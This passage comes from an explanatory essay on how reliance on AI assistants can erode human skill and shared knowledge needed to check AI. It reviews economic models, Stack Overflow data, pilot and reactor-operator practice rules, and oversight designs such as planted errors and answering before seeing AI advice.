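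In an office, the response depends a lot on habit and deadlines. It is weak if a caseworker who finds medical deductions hard asks the assistant about those and works out everything else herself. It is strong if one bad week with deductions leads her to start every file by asking the assistant. Rules can also limit reliance. If everyone had to work one claim in five by hand, as regulators make pilots log a minimum number of landings, *r* could not exceed 0.8 and skill could not fall below 0.2.

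People who doubt their ability seem to question AI less. But whether reliance on AI feeds on itself depends on how much more work people hand over for each bit of skill they lose, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### Models in which people choose how much to rely

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use almost the same rule for skill, so an analyst who gives half her work to AI ends up with half her potential skill. They work out how much AI a manager would have her use if the manager foresaw the loss. When a tool helps everyone equally, the best amount doesn't depend on her skill, so reliance doesn't feed on itself, but the manager may still choose to let her skill decline. With their example values and a moderately useful tool, output rises by about 11% at first and ends about 2% below where it began. A manager who cares mostly about the next few quarters will accept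 this outcome more readily than a worker with thirty years of career ahead of her.

The manager might not notice. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends this model to whole cohorts of staff, points out that AI raises short-run output whether or not people are still learning, so output figures can't show whether they are.

Reliance on AI can also correct itself if AI is much more useful to people who know the subject. Skilled workers then use it more, and an analyst whose skill slips gets less out of it, does more of the work herself and improves again. If AI works about as well for anybody, less skilled people have more reason to use it. Caosun and Aral find that in this case an experienced worker can reach her full potential while a novice loses all her skill.

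*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who adjust their reliance by comparing the AI's results with their own. If the share of work handed over is fixed, skill settles at one level, as in the toy model. If people adjust that share, they settle at either full skill and no reliance or no skill and full reliance. Suppose the AI's skill and the person's starting skill are both 0.5. With the paper's standard settings, she reaches full skill if she starts by handing over less than a third of her tasks, and loses all her skill if she starts by handing over more. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, starting with one task in nine, or even fewer, is enough for her to lose it all.

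That result assumes that a fully practised person beats the AI. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the range of starting points that lead to recovery shrinks to nothing. In subjects where AI already does better than the best people, comparing results would push everyone towards handing over the work. They might then keep up their skill only for other reasons, such as a duty to check the AI's work.

People also copy each other. In a model by Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, workers imitate colleagues who are doing better, and expert work is worth 1. If AI-assisted work is worth between 0.32 and 1, a group that doesn't use AI stays that way, and so does a group that relies on it completely. The second group can return to independent work only if someone stops using AI and regains enough skill to be worth copying before giving up. Whether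 that happens depends on how fast people relearn. How fast they forgot doesn't affect it, though it does affect how easily a group gets stuck. Lambiotte also simulated a boost to AI's value, such as temporarily low prices. When the boost lasted 15 periods, every simulated group went back to independent work afterward, and when it lasted 17, none did. That is about four months if people reconsider their use of AI once a week, but it isn't a forecast, because Lambiotte didn't fit the model to data.

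The model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) can also settle into either of two states, and skill comes back if someone withdraws the tool early enough. The paper draws on memory research that distinguishes knowledge people have lost from knowledge they still have but can't retrieve, roughly the difference between a caseworker who needs to start again and one who needs a refresher.

Other forces can counteract the loop. In the model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted work loses value as more people use the same tools, because the work becomes more alike. Reliance becomes entrenched only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. The effect might protect novelists and designers, but probably not staff in a benefits office, whose decisions aren't valued for their originality.

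### A better checker and a weaker reserve

All these models concern how well people do the work. Gan and Gan, in a September 2026 paper that also reviews the evidence on pilots and endoscopists, instead model how well people catch errors, which is closer to the question here. In their model, an organisation has to detect a certain kind of error with help from an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

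They measure detection with the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Suppose a county plants mistakes in some of its refusals and asks a caseworker to flag the wrong ones. Her hit rate is the share of wrong refusals she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound refusals she flags by mistake. The index uses both, so that she can't score well just by flagging everything:

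d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A caseworker who flags half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.645. One who flags both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

If the sources of evidence are independent, their squared indices add up:

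d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people without training in the task would notice, and Gan and Gan set it at 0.25. The squares add for the same reason that averaging several independent measurements gives a more precise result.

A better checker makes human skill less valuable because it leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose staff whose skill adds 0.48 improve by one unit. With no checker, the share of errors they catch at 5% false alarms rises from 21% to 37%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, it rises from 53% to 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it rises only from 99.3% to 99.5%, which would hardly justify a training course. *Human-AI Complementarity* found a related effect in fact-checking, where AI assistance stopped helping human raters when their unassisted accuracy improved from 75% to 83%.

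In the model, an organisation's staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless the organisation renews it, either by keeping them on routine work, which is slower than leaving that work to the AI, or by training them. The organisation chooses whatever minimises the cost of this upkeep plus the expected harm from missed errors. The table shows where it ends up after many periods in which the checker worked.

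| Checker | Checker's own d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong checker's row is easy to reproduce by hand. While the checker works, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09. Subtracting 1.645 for the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 2.445, and 99.3% of a bell curve lies below that. When the checker fails, d′² drops to 0.73 and d′ to 0.854. Subtracting 1.645 leaves −0.791, and 21.5% of the curve lies below that.

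Replacing the weak checker with the strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no training in the task would catch about 13%. Gan and Gan simulated all these figures with inputs chosen for illustration, so they are not failure rates for any real organisation.

The organisation in the model bears the full harm from missed errors and knows that skill fades, but still lets it fade. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, and its total costs are also lower with the strong checker. The strong checker looks worse only if errors during an outage matter more than others or are more common, as they might be if the same software update broke the checker and introduced the errors. If the organisation bears only 30% of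 the harm, it keeps even less skill. With the middling checker, it then catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

Reliance doesn't feed on itself here, because the organisation cuts practice in response to the better checker, regardless of how skilled its staff are. Their skill then settles at a new, lower level. When the checker fails, the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, and detection with the formerly strong checker rises from 21.5% to 36% after one period and 63% after five. But AI keeps improving, and each better checker would again lower the level at which skill settles.

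Rebuilding also takes time that an organisation may not have. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that starts with 1 has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, which is too little when it needs the skill. To have enough for the present decision and the next three, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372. It can start with less if trainees are already on the way, or if doing the checks by hand during the outage keeps staff in practice. This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the organisation makes its decisions, so it holds even if the rest of the model is wrong.

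### Where the result fails

The model assumes that people and the checker can substitute for each other, but some checkers make expert judgement more valuable. A tool that lists unusual features of a refusal might be useless to a recruit and very useful to a veteran, so an office that bought it would have a reason to maintain its veterans' skills. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data analysis with an AI agent. Novices accepted the agent's output, while experts questioned it. Expertise mattered more for producing a valid result that the person could defend than for producing one that looked finished. In work like that, better AI could raise the value of expertise, though a study of 20 people can't show whether employers respond by preserving it.

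Even in Gan and Gan's own equations, there is a narrow exception in which evidence from people and evidence from the checker can each make the other more useful. It applies only when the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate under about 2.3% and the checker and the baseline together catch fewer than half the errors.

People may also add nothing when the AI is working properly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, in both cases by about half a standard deviation. If people who intervene only make a strong AI checker worse, their skill matters only when the checker fails. The value of that skill then depends on how often the checker fails, and a better checker no longer lowers it by itself.

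Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) study that situation in *Managing the Human Fallback*. They separate an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In their model, a firm keeps people involved so that they can step in when the AI fails. If workers can't easily leave, the firm gives the most hands-on work to the least skilled, because they have the most to gain and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. That reverses the fourth step, since the people who know least rely on AI least. But if workers can move to other employers, the firm may switch its effort to more skilled staff, who value the practice more and might otherwise leave.

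The organisation may also lose less skill than it does in the model. If skill in a task fades slowly, or cheap training replaces the lost practice, a better checker does little harm. Gan and Gan propose testing this by giving a checker to teams in random order.

### An AI that explains

An AI assistant that explains why the county refused a claim is useful to the caseworker in much the same way as the checker in the model. It helps her spot wrong refusals, it is usually right, and while it is right her own knowledge of the rules adds little. An office with an excellent assistant therefore has the same reason to cut back on practice.

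In Gan and Gan's model, everyone knows when the checker is down, and the organisation starts rebuilding expertise the same day. But an assistant that leaves disabled clients out of the rule on medical costs sounds as fluent as when it is right, so nobody calls the veterans back or starts a training course. Gan and Gan's calculations apply only once someone recognises the failure. They suggest regular tests on new cases, but testing the assistant this way would require someone who still knew the right answers.

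The caseworker's knowledge also probably wouldn't be independent of the assistant. If she learned the medical deduction from it, she has the same gap, and adding her skill to the assistant's evidence counts one source twice. A team could then look well staffed but catch hardly any of the errors that matter. This is probably a bigger problem than forgetting for people who understand benefits law mainly through AI explanations.

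However, explanations can teach people much more than a simple flag can. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned from AI explanations when they had to reach the decision themselves, while people who got recommendations made better decisions at the time but didn't learn as much. Huang and Vishnoi tried a version of their model in which people learn from the AI's work on the tasks they hand over. In that version, the low level at which people's skill settles rises above zero, and if they learn from the AI as strongly as they forget, they end up with half its skill. But they still hand over everything, and half the assistant's skill, learned from the assistant, is unlikely to help them much in catching its mistakes.

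Explanations also take effort to read, and when they take a lot, they can make people more inclined to defer to a machine, according to the evidence review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The review also found that actively verifying a machine's answers can make people less complacent. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs an organisation to motivate people to oversee it. That would be true even if caseworkers had lost none of their expertise.

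## Can a whole society lose the knowledge it needs to judge AI?

An office whose caseworkers have all forgotten the medical deduction can hire someone from another county who remembers it, as long as some caseworkers elsewhere still handle claims without AI. If every office relies on the same assistant, there may eventually be no one to hire who remembers the deduction.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a model to show that accurate AI advice can, under certain conditions, shrink the knowledge a society shares until none is left, even if everyone uses the advice sensibly.

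### Shared knowledge and the case at hand

Good decisions in the model need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge applies to many people's problems, such as the rule that disabled clients can deduct medical costs at any age. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as the fact that a particular client is disabled and takes taxis to hospital. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, the client's taxi receipts don't help a caseworker who has never heard of the medical deduction.

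People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. When the caseworker works out why the county left out the fares, she learns about this woman and also a little about how counties apply the rule, which she may pass on to colleagues. She does the work to get the claim right, and nobody rewards her for what her colleagues learn. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits from the repair, while a clear public write-up would mostly benefit strangers.

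If an AI advises the caseworker on individual cases, she gains less by working out the taxi fares herself. The better its answer, the less effort she makes and the less she adds to what everyone knows. People in the model always choose the amount of effort that is best for them, and the advice leaves each of them better off on the day. But they ignore the small loss to everyone else when they make less effort, as they did before AI.

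### How the shared stock rises and falls

Acemoglu and colleagues treat general knowledge as an estimate of something that keeps changing. They measure the stock of it, *X*, by the precision of the estimate, which is one divided by its variance. A stock of 4 means that the estimate is typically off by half a unit. Each period the stock changes as follows:

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + λ × *I* × *e*) + Σ²

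Here *e* is the effort each person makes, *I* is the size of the group that pools what it learns, and λ is how much a unit of effort reveals about the general question. Their product is the amount people add to the stock. Σ² is how far the truth drifts before the next period, for example because a state rewrites its rules or a new disease appears. Drift makes old knowledge less accurate even if nobody forgets anything. In a subject where nothing changes, Σ² is zero and the stock never shrinks.

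As a made-up example, suppose Σ² is 0.05 and the stock is 4. If people's effort adds 1 each period, the stock stays at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice halves their effort, the stock falls to 3.67 after one period and 3.45 after two, and would settle at 2.92 if effort fell no further. The loss would be modest. If people count as right about the general question when their estimate is within one unit of the truth, they would be right 91% of the time instead of 95%.

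But people's effort does fall further, because working on their own case is useful only if they also get the general question right. A smaller stock of general knowledge therefore makes the work less rewarding, and as people do less of it, the stock shrinks again.

### When the stock goes to zero

If general knowledge reaches zero, it stays there, because nobody gains by working on their own case and so nobody adds to it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's advice about each case is as accurate as before, but people no longer know enough to use it.

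Whether a society slides towards collapse depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. In the model, the burden of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1. When α is close to 1, each extra unit of effort is hardly more burdensome than the last, so people cut their effort sharply if the reward falls a little. If the stock of knowledge is already tiny and then halves, a quarter of the previous effort is enough to keep it from shrinking further. The table shows how much effort people actually make.

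| α | Effort after the stock halves, as a share of before | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | Grows back |
| 1.25 | 25% | Borderline |
| 1.2 | 18% | Shrinks towards zero |

When α is below 5/4, a society that has lost most of its general knowledge loses the rest. A society with plenty can still keep it, provided that AI advice isn't too accurate. The tipping point between these outcomes rises as advice becomes more accurate, so a society needs more general knowledge to avoid losing it all. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge goes to zero no matter how much the society started with.

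Above α = 5/4, any positive starting stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level, though better AI advice still lowers that level. As advice improves, people's well-being first rises and later falls, because improving an AI that is already good at individual cases helps them little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm.

Pooling knowledge has the opposite effect. If caseworkers share what they find out with a thousand colleagues instead of fifty, the same effort adds more to shared knowledge, which in turn makes effort more worthwhile. Better pooling always helps in this model, but slowly, because in large groups each equal increase in the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate takes several times as many people. It may also matter who does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model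 in which replacing specialised AI systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

### Making AI worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random error to AI advice, because accurate advice discourages learning. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator blocks AI advice on individual cases until people have rebuilt that knowledge. The regulator then allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy safely below the level that causes general knowledge to collapse.

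This would have serious drawbacks. During the ban people would have to manage without the advice, and afterwards patients and benefits claimants would get worse advice than the AI could give them. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average well-being over an unlimited future, so losses during the ban don't affect their assessment, however long it lasts. The regulator would also need to know α and the collapse threshold. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company wants to degrade its own product and that governments could hardly verify a limit across borders. They would rather strengthen pooling, which the model also supports.

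Limiting the AI's accuracy might not work. People in the model know exactly how accurate the advice is and rely on it less when it gets worse, but the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study followed good and bad chatbots alike. If people don't notice that an AI has become less accurate, the limit gives them more wrong answers without any extra practice.

### Knowledge from machines and from veterans

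In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption was already doubtful when the paper came out in February 2026, and OpenAI's mathematics papers in October made it more doubtful. Kallel and El Louadi consider it the model's most vulnerable assumption, and mention AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human effort. They think it can be truly new where a machine can verify the results, as in games or formal proofs, but less so where verification is slow. Their formula adds a fixed amount of it to the stock each period, on top of what people add. The stock then can't collapse completely, but better advice still lowers it, and how much remains depends on how much AI adds. With the made-up numbers above,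 if people stop learning altogether and AI adds 0.1 each period, the stock settles at about 1.37, and people are right about the general question 76% of the time. If AI adds 1, the stock stays at 4.

The extension assumes that AI's advice improves while its discoveries stay constant. In practice, the same progress has probably improved both, so the result may be too pessimistic for subjects like mathematics.

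In another respect, the model is too optimistic. It assumes that everyone in the group acquires general knowledge without effort, as if every caseworker had already read and remembered the state's manual. It would also count a theorem with a machine-checked proof as general knowledge, even if no human understood it. But to judge an AI explanation, a person needs knowledge that she can recall or at least recognise, and a society could lose much of that even as its recorded knowledge grows.

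In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in it is identical, makes one choice about effort, and learns only to solve a personal problem. Real populations have overlapping generations, and Robbins cites anthropologists who found that roughly a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Much of their work helps younger relatives survive. Experienced professionals similarly teach and correct others for reasons that AI advice doesn't weaken. Even a few such people would add some knowledge every period, which would remove the zero-knowledge trap in the same way as synthetic data.

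Robbins's mathematics is right, but it rules out only total loss. If the veterans' contribution is as small as the 0.1 in the example, most of the stock of knowledge is still lost. Bainbridge's worry about later generations also applies, since recruits who leave claims to the assistant may never become veterans.

### Would people really stop learning?

Collapse requires α below 5/4, which is a quite demanding condition. It means that a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than a third. Nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and Kallel and El Louadi treat this as the most important gap. They expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to respond much less, because licences, liability and reputation keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes collapse less likely. The answer probably differs by occupation, so a society could lose its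 knowledge of benefits law while keeping its knowledge of medicine.

Kallel and El Louadi also recall that Socrates worried about writing much as people now worry about AI. They think the long history of false alarms should lower estimates of the danger, although they grant that AI replaces reasoning, not only memory.

One test they propose is whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. They call this decline the model's most distinctive prediction, but in the basic model the AI's accuracy never changes. Other researchers have modelled an AI that does get worse.

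Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) present one such model in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. It tracks human thinking, the quality of the data people produce, and the ability of AI trained on those data. They report a threshold of reliance beyond which all three decline, and say that the model is conceptual and not quantitatively validated. The equations don't seem to contain a real tipping point. They treat reliance as a fixed number and are otherwise linear, so for any reliance above zero, the system always returns to a single steady state, which falls smoothly as reliance increases. The reported threshold is where the simulated curve bends most.

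In the model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), people can find something out for themselves at a cost or ask an AI at almost no cost. The AI learns from what people write, including answers they copied from it, and some facts change between versions of the AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3. At first nearly everyone gains by asking. As more people ask, outdated copies fill the AI's training text and its accuracy falls. At 70% accuracy, asking is worth no more than finding out, so the share of people who find out stops shrinking. People end up no better off on average than they were without AI, unless they differ in what learning costs them, in which case those who find it hardest gain.

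When shared knowledge gets worse, finding out for oneself becomes relatively more attractive in Le's model, which stops the decline. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model it becomes less attractive, because one's own findings are useless without the general knowledge. Le's model seems closer to the caseworker who notices that the assistant is unreliable and can still open the manual. But Le keeps the cost of finding out constant, and it would surely be higher for someone who had never learned the rules. If reliance raised that cost from 0.3 to 0.5, the AI's accuracy in Le's model would settle at 50%.

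In Le's model, letting people check the AI's answer and find out for themselves when it is wrong raises their average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93, and it stays there. This holds when a check reduces the payoff by 0.05. If a check reduces it by more than 0.21, the advantage disappears. Le assumes that a check always reveals a mistake, and has tested the result only in simulations.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

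MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions:

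| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* has lower figures for some recent months, but they show the same collapse. As the table shows, questions had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the only cause. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three years after ChatGPT appeared, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below where the earlier trend would have put them.

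Basic questions declined faster than advanced ones. Han and colleagues classed questions about Python, the most common language on the site, by difficulty. The basic share fell from about a third to 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists. But the whole site had 92% fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022, so if Python questions fell by the same proportion, the number of advanced ones fell by about 70%.

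Researchers disagree about who is leaving online communities. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven sites in the same network as Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the regulars hardly changed. But according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

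Both could be true if experts stay on the site but write less. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found something like this in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, while people who had mainly asked them began to answer more. The new answers from these askers were worded more like ChatGPT's, and a smaller share of them were accepted. On the site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, experts had begun to contribute less even earlier. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), the share of accepted answers written by users of very high reputation fell from 54% in 2020 to 11% in 2022.

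None of this shows that programmers know less. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a company executive objects that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance. Kallel and El Louadi also think that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and internal company documents. In the model's terms, effort could then be unchanged and only the pooling would be worse. That would still matter for judging AI, because other programmers can correct a bad answer on a public site but can't see one in a private chat.

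Kim and colleagues cite similar research on Wikipedia, which found that views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would write. But they also cite a study of the discussion site Reddit that found newcomers posted more in factual forums after ChatGPT appeared.

### Where the next experts learn

Much professional knowledge never appears online, because juniors learn it by working beside someone experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this with people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. She has no savings and can't borrow against her future earnings, so she does routine work in exchange for her training.

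When machines take over routine work, each of the best experts needs fewer novices. Suppose the county's best benefits specialist used to train six recruits and now, with an AI assistant, needs only two. The other four can still find jobs elsewhere, but they learn from people who know less, and later they have less to teach. The next generation can therefore be less skilled even if the total number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. Output rises as soon as firms automate the routine work, and any harm comes later, when the novices who had worse mentors become the experts. In Ide's model, the specialist may also need more recruits than before, if the assistant saves her so much time on supervision that she can take on many more claims.

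Ide thinks the evidence so far fits the pessimistic case better. Several studies have found that young workers' employment has weakened relative to that of older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. None of these studies tracks whom the juniors end up learning from, and on that question Ide has only anecdotes, such as graduates taking jobs at smaller firms. Han and colleagues found that the extra pay for knowing a particular programming language fell more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. That is weak evidence, since 17 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about one time in six.

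## What keeps people able to check AI?

A benefits office saves money immediately when it lets its staff's skills fade, but much of the harm comes years later and some of it falls on other offices. Few managers will therefore pay for practice unless someone requires it, as regulators do in nuclear power and aviation.

### Required practice

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, American reactor operators must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty. According to Gan and Gan, operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These exercises matter because an operator can work all her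 shifts without anything going wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operator licence rules among those the agency is revising, but the shift minimum was still in force in July.

The rule for airline pilots is much less demanding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days, and pilots can do them in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

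Neither rule specifies how much the person must do by hand. A reactor shift spent mostly watching automatic systems seems to count, and so does a landing with a lot of computer help. Landings also mainly exercise aircraft handling, the skill that lasts longest. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study could still handle the aircraft but had trouble navigating and keeping track of where they were. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it counted closed files as practice.

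In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload was low. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce a pilot's manual skills.

Three years later, it was unclear whether this had worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports on visits to nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew in them. FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation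 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Graded tests didn't answer the question either because, according to one pilot who conducts them, most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could.

Asking the pilots how often they flew by hand wouldn't have revealed much about their skill. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores for manoeuvres on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4.

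The FAA has since required simulator training in some manual skills, including what to do when the airspeed readings are unreliable. When they faced this fault, 15 of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots set off the stall warning. For everyday flights, the FAA has continued to give only advice, first in 2017, as reported in Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017), and then in its own *Flightpath Management* (2022). The European regulator EASA's bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is not mandatory either.

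The evidence that practice minimums preserve skill is indirect. Pilots who have recently flown by hand do better in simulators, but they may also be more motivated. The more useful lesson for the benefits office is probably about keeping records. If it tells caseworkers to work one claim in five by hand, somebody else has to choose the claims, or caseworkers will pick the easy ones, and somebody has to mark them.

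### Testing people without the AI

Gan and Gan would base the amount of practice on a target for catching errors, not on hours. The office decides what share of wrong refusals its staff must catch when the assistant is unavailable, tests staff on new cases, and adds practice if they fall short. If real errors are too rare to fill a test, the office can plant wrong refusals among ones it knows are sound. Software testers have long planted faults in programs for the same reason.

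Somebody has to know the right answers, and those answers can't come from the assistant. California's records of decided appeals could supply some. Appealed refusals aren't typical, but in each one a person has already examined the agency's reasons and ruled on them.

Gan and Gan suggest testing the staff alone, the assistant alone and the two together. Suppose that the staff catch 50% of wrong refusals and the assistant catches 80%, each flagging 5% of the sound ones by mistake. If they notice different things, the two together should catch about 91% in Gan and Gan's model. If they catch only 80%, the staff are adding nothing, either because they defer to the assistant or because they know only what it knows. (Some of the gap can also arise because the assistant gives a bare yes or no when it could show how sure it is.)

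Such tests need a lot of cases. In a test with 100 wrong refusals and 100 sound ones, a team that seems to catch 50% of the wrong ones might really catch from about 31% to 69%. With that much uncertainty, the test could easily miss a year's loss of skill, so an office would have to pool results across people or wait longer between tests.

Mitchell and colleagues would also plant errors in the AI's everyday output. When someone misses one, the organisation could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. Planted errors can reveal lapses in attention that a scheduled exam can't, because a caseworker sitting an exam knows to be suspicious. In *EduPanel*, experts reviewing ratings of teaching videos caught only 55% of even the largest planted errors.

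Planted errors could teach people as well as test them. The caseworker's main handicap is that she rarely learns when she has passed on a false explanation. If the office planted the error, it can tell her the same afternoon. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who got a bonus and immediate feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often as people who got neither.

Planting errors to test reviewers has drawbacks. People get better at finding the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but the missing exceptions that do most harm may be the ones nobody thought of. Predictable tests can also mislead. The audit cites a 2013 NASA study which found that pilots' practised responses to scripted emergencies may not carry over to less predictable ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring how carefully people review is workplace surveillance, which an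 employer could later use to judge their performance. If staff come to see planted errors as traps, they may flag everything.

### Answering first, and AI that teaches

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The caseworker would write down whether the county should have deducted the woman's taxi fares, and only then read the assistant's claim that people under sixty can't deduct medical costs. If she had written "yes, she's disabled", she would see the disagreement and check the manual. If she had never heard of the exception for disabled people, she would give the same wrong answer as the assistant.

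In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI with 199 people, who swapped ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from an AI. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for companies that sell assistants. The experiment measured how people did while they had the AI, not what they could do later without it.

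Harsh Kumar and colleagues did test people afterwards. About 1,200 people practised SAT-style mathematics problems and then solved new ones alone. Those who had read a language model's explanations did better than those who had seen only the correct answers, and the benefit was largest for people who had to attempt each problem before reading the explanation. These results support both attempting problems first and learning from AI explanations, at least in school mathematics and over a short time.

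The trial at 19 universities, where most instructors made students attempt a problem first, and the Turkish trial of a tutor that gave hints both fit this, but neither isolated the effect of answering first. The people in all these trials were learning something or doing it casually. Answering first gives an experienced caseworker unassisted practice, which should help her keep her skill, but these trials did not test that prediction.

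Other designers want AI to teach people while they work. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called SHIELD, which runs beside a programmer's coding agent. In the paper's example, the coding agent changes how a payment program retries failed messages, so that it waits longer after each failure and varies the delay at random. SHIELD looks at the agent's stated reasons and a record of what the programmer seems to know, then queues a question about the main idea. If her answer shows a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson and afterwards checks whether she understood.

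Mehra and colleagues have not yet measured whether anybody learns from this. They let the programmer decide when to open the queue, to avoid interrupting her work. This is likely to be a problem, because a programmer with a deadline may never open it. The lessons also depend on the coding agent's own account of why it did something, and an AI both writes the lessons and marks the answers. If the agent is mistaken about payment retries, the programmer could pass the final test by learning the mistake.

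### Overseers who wear out

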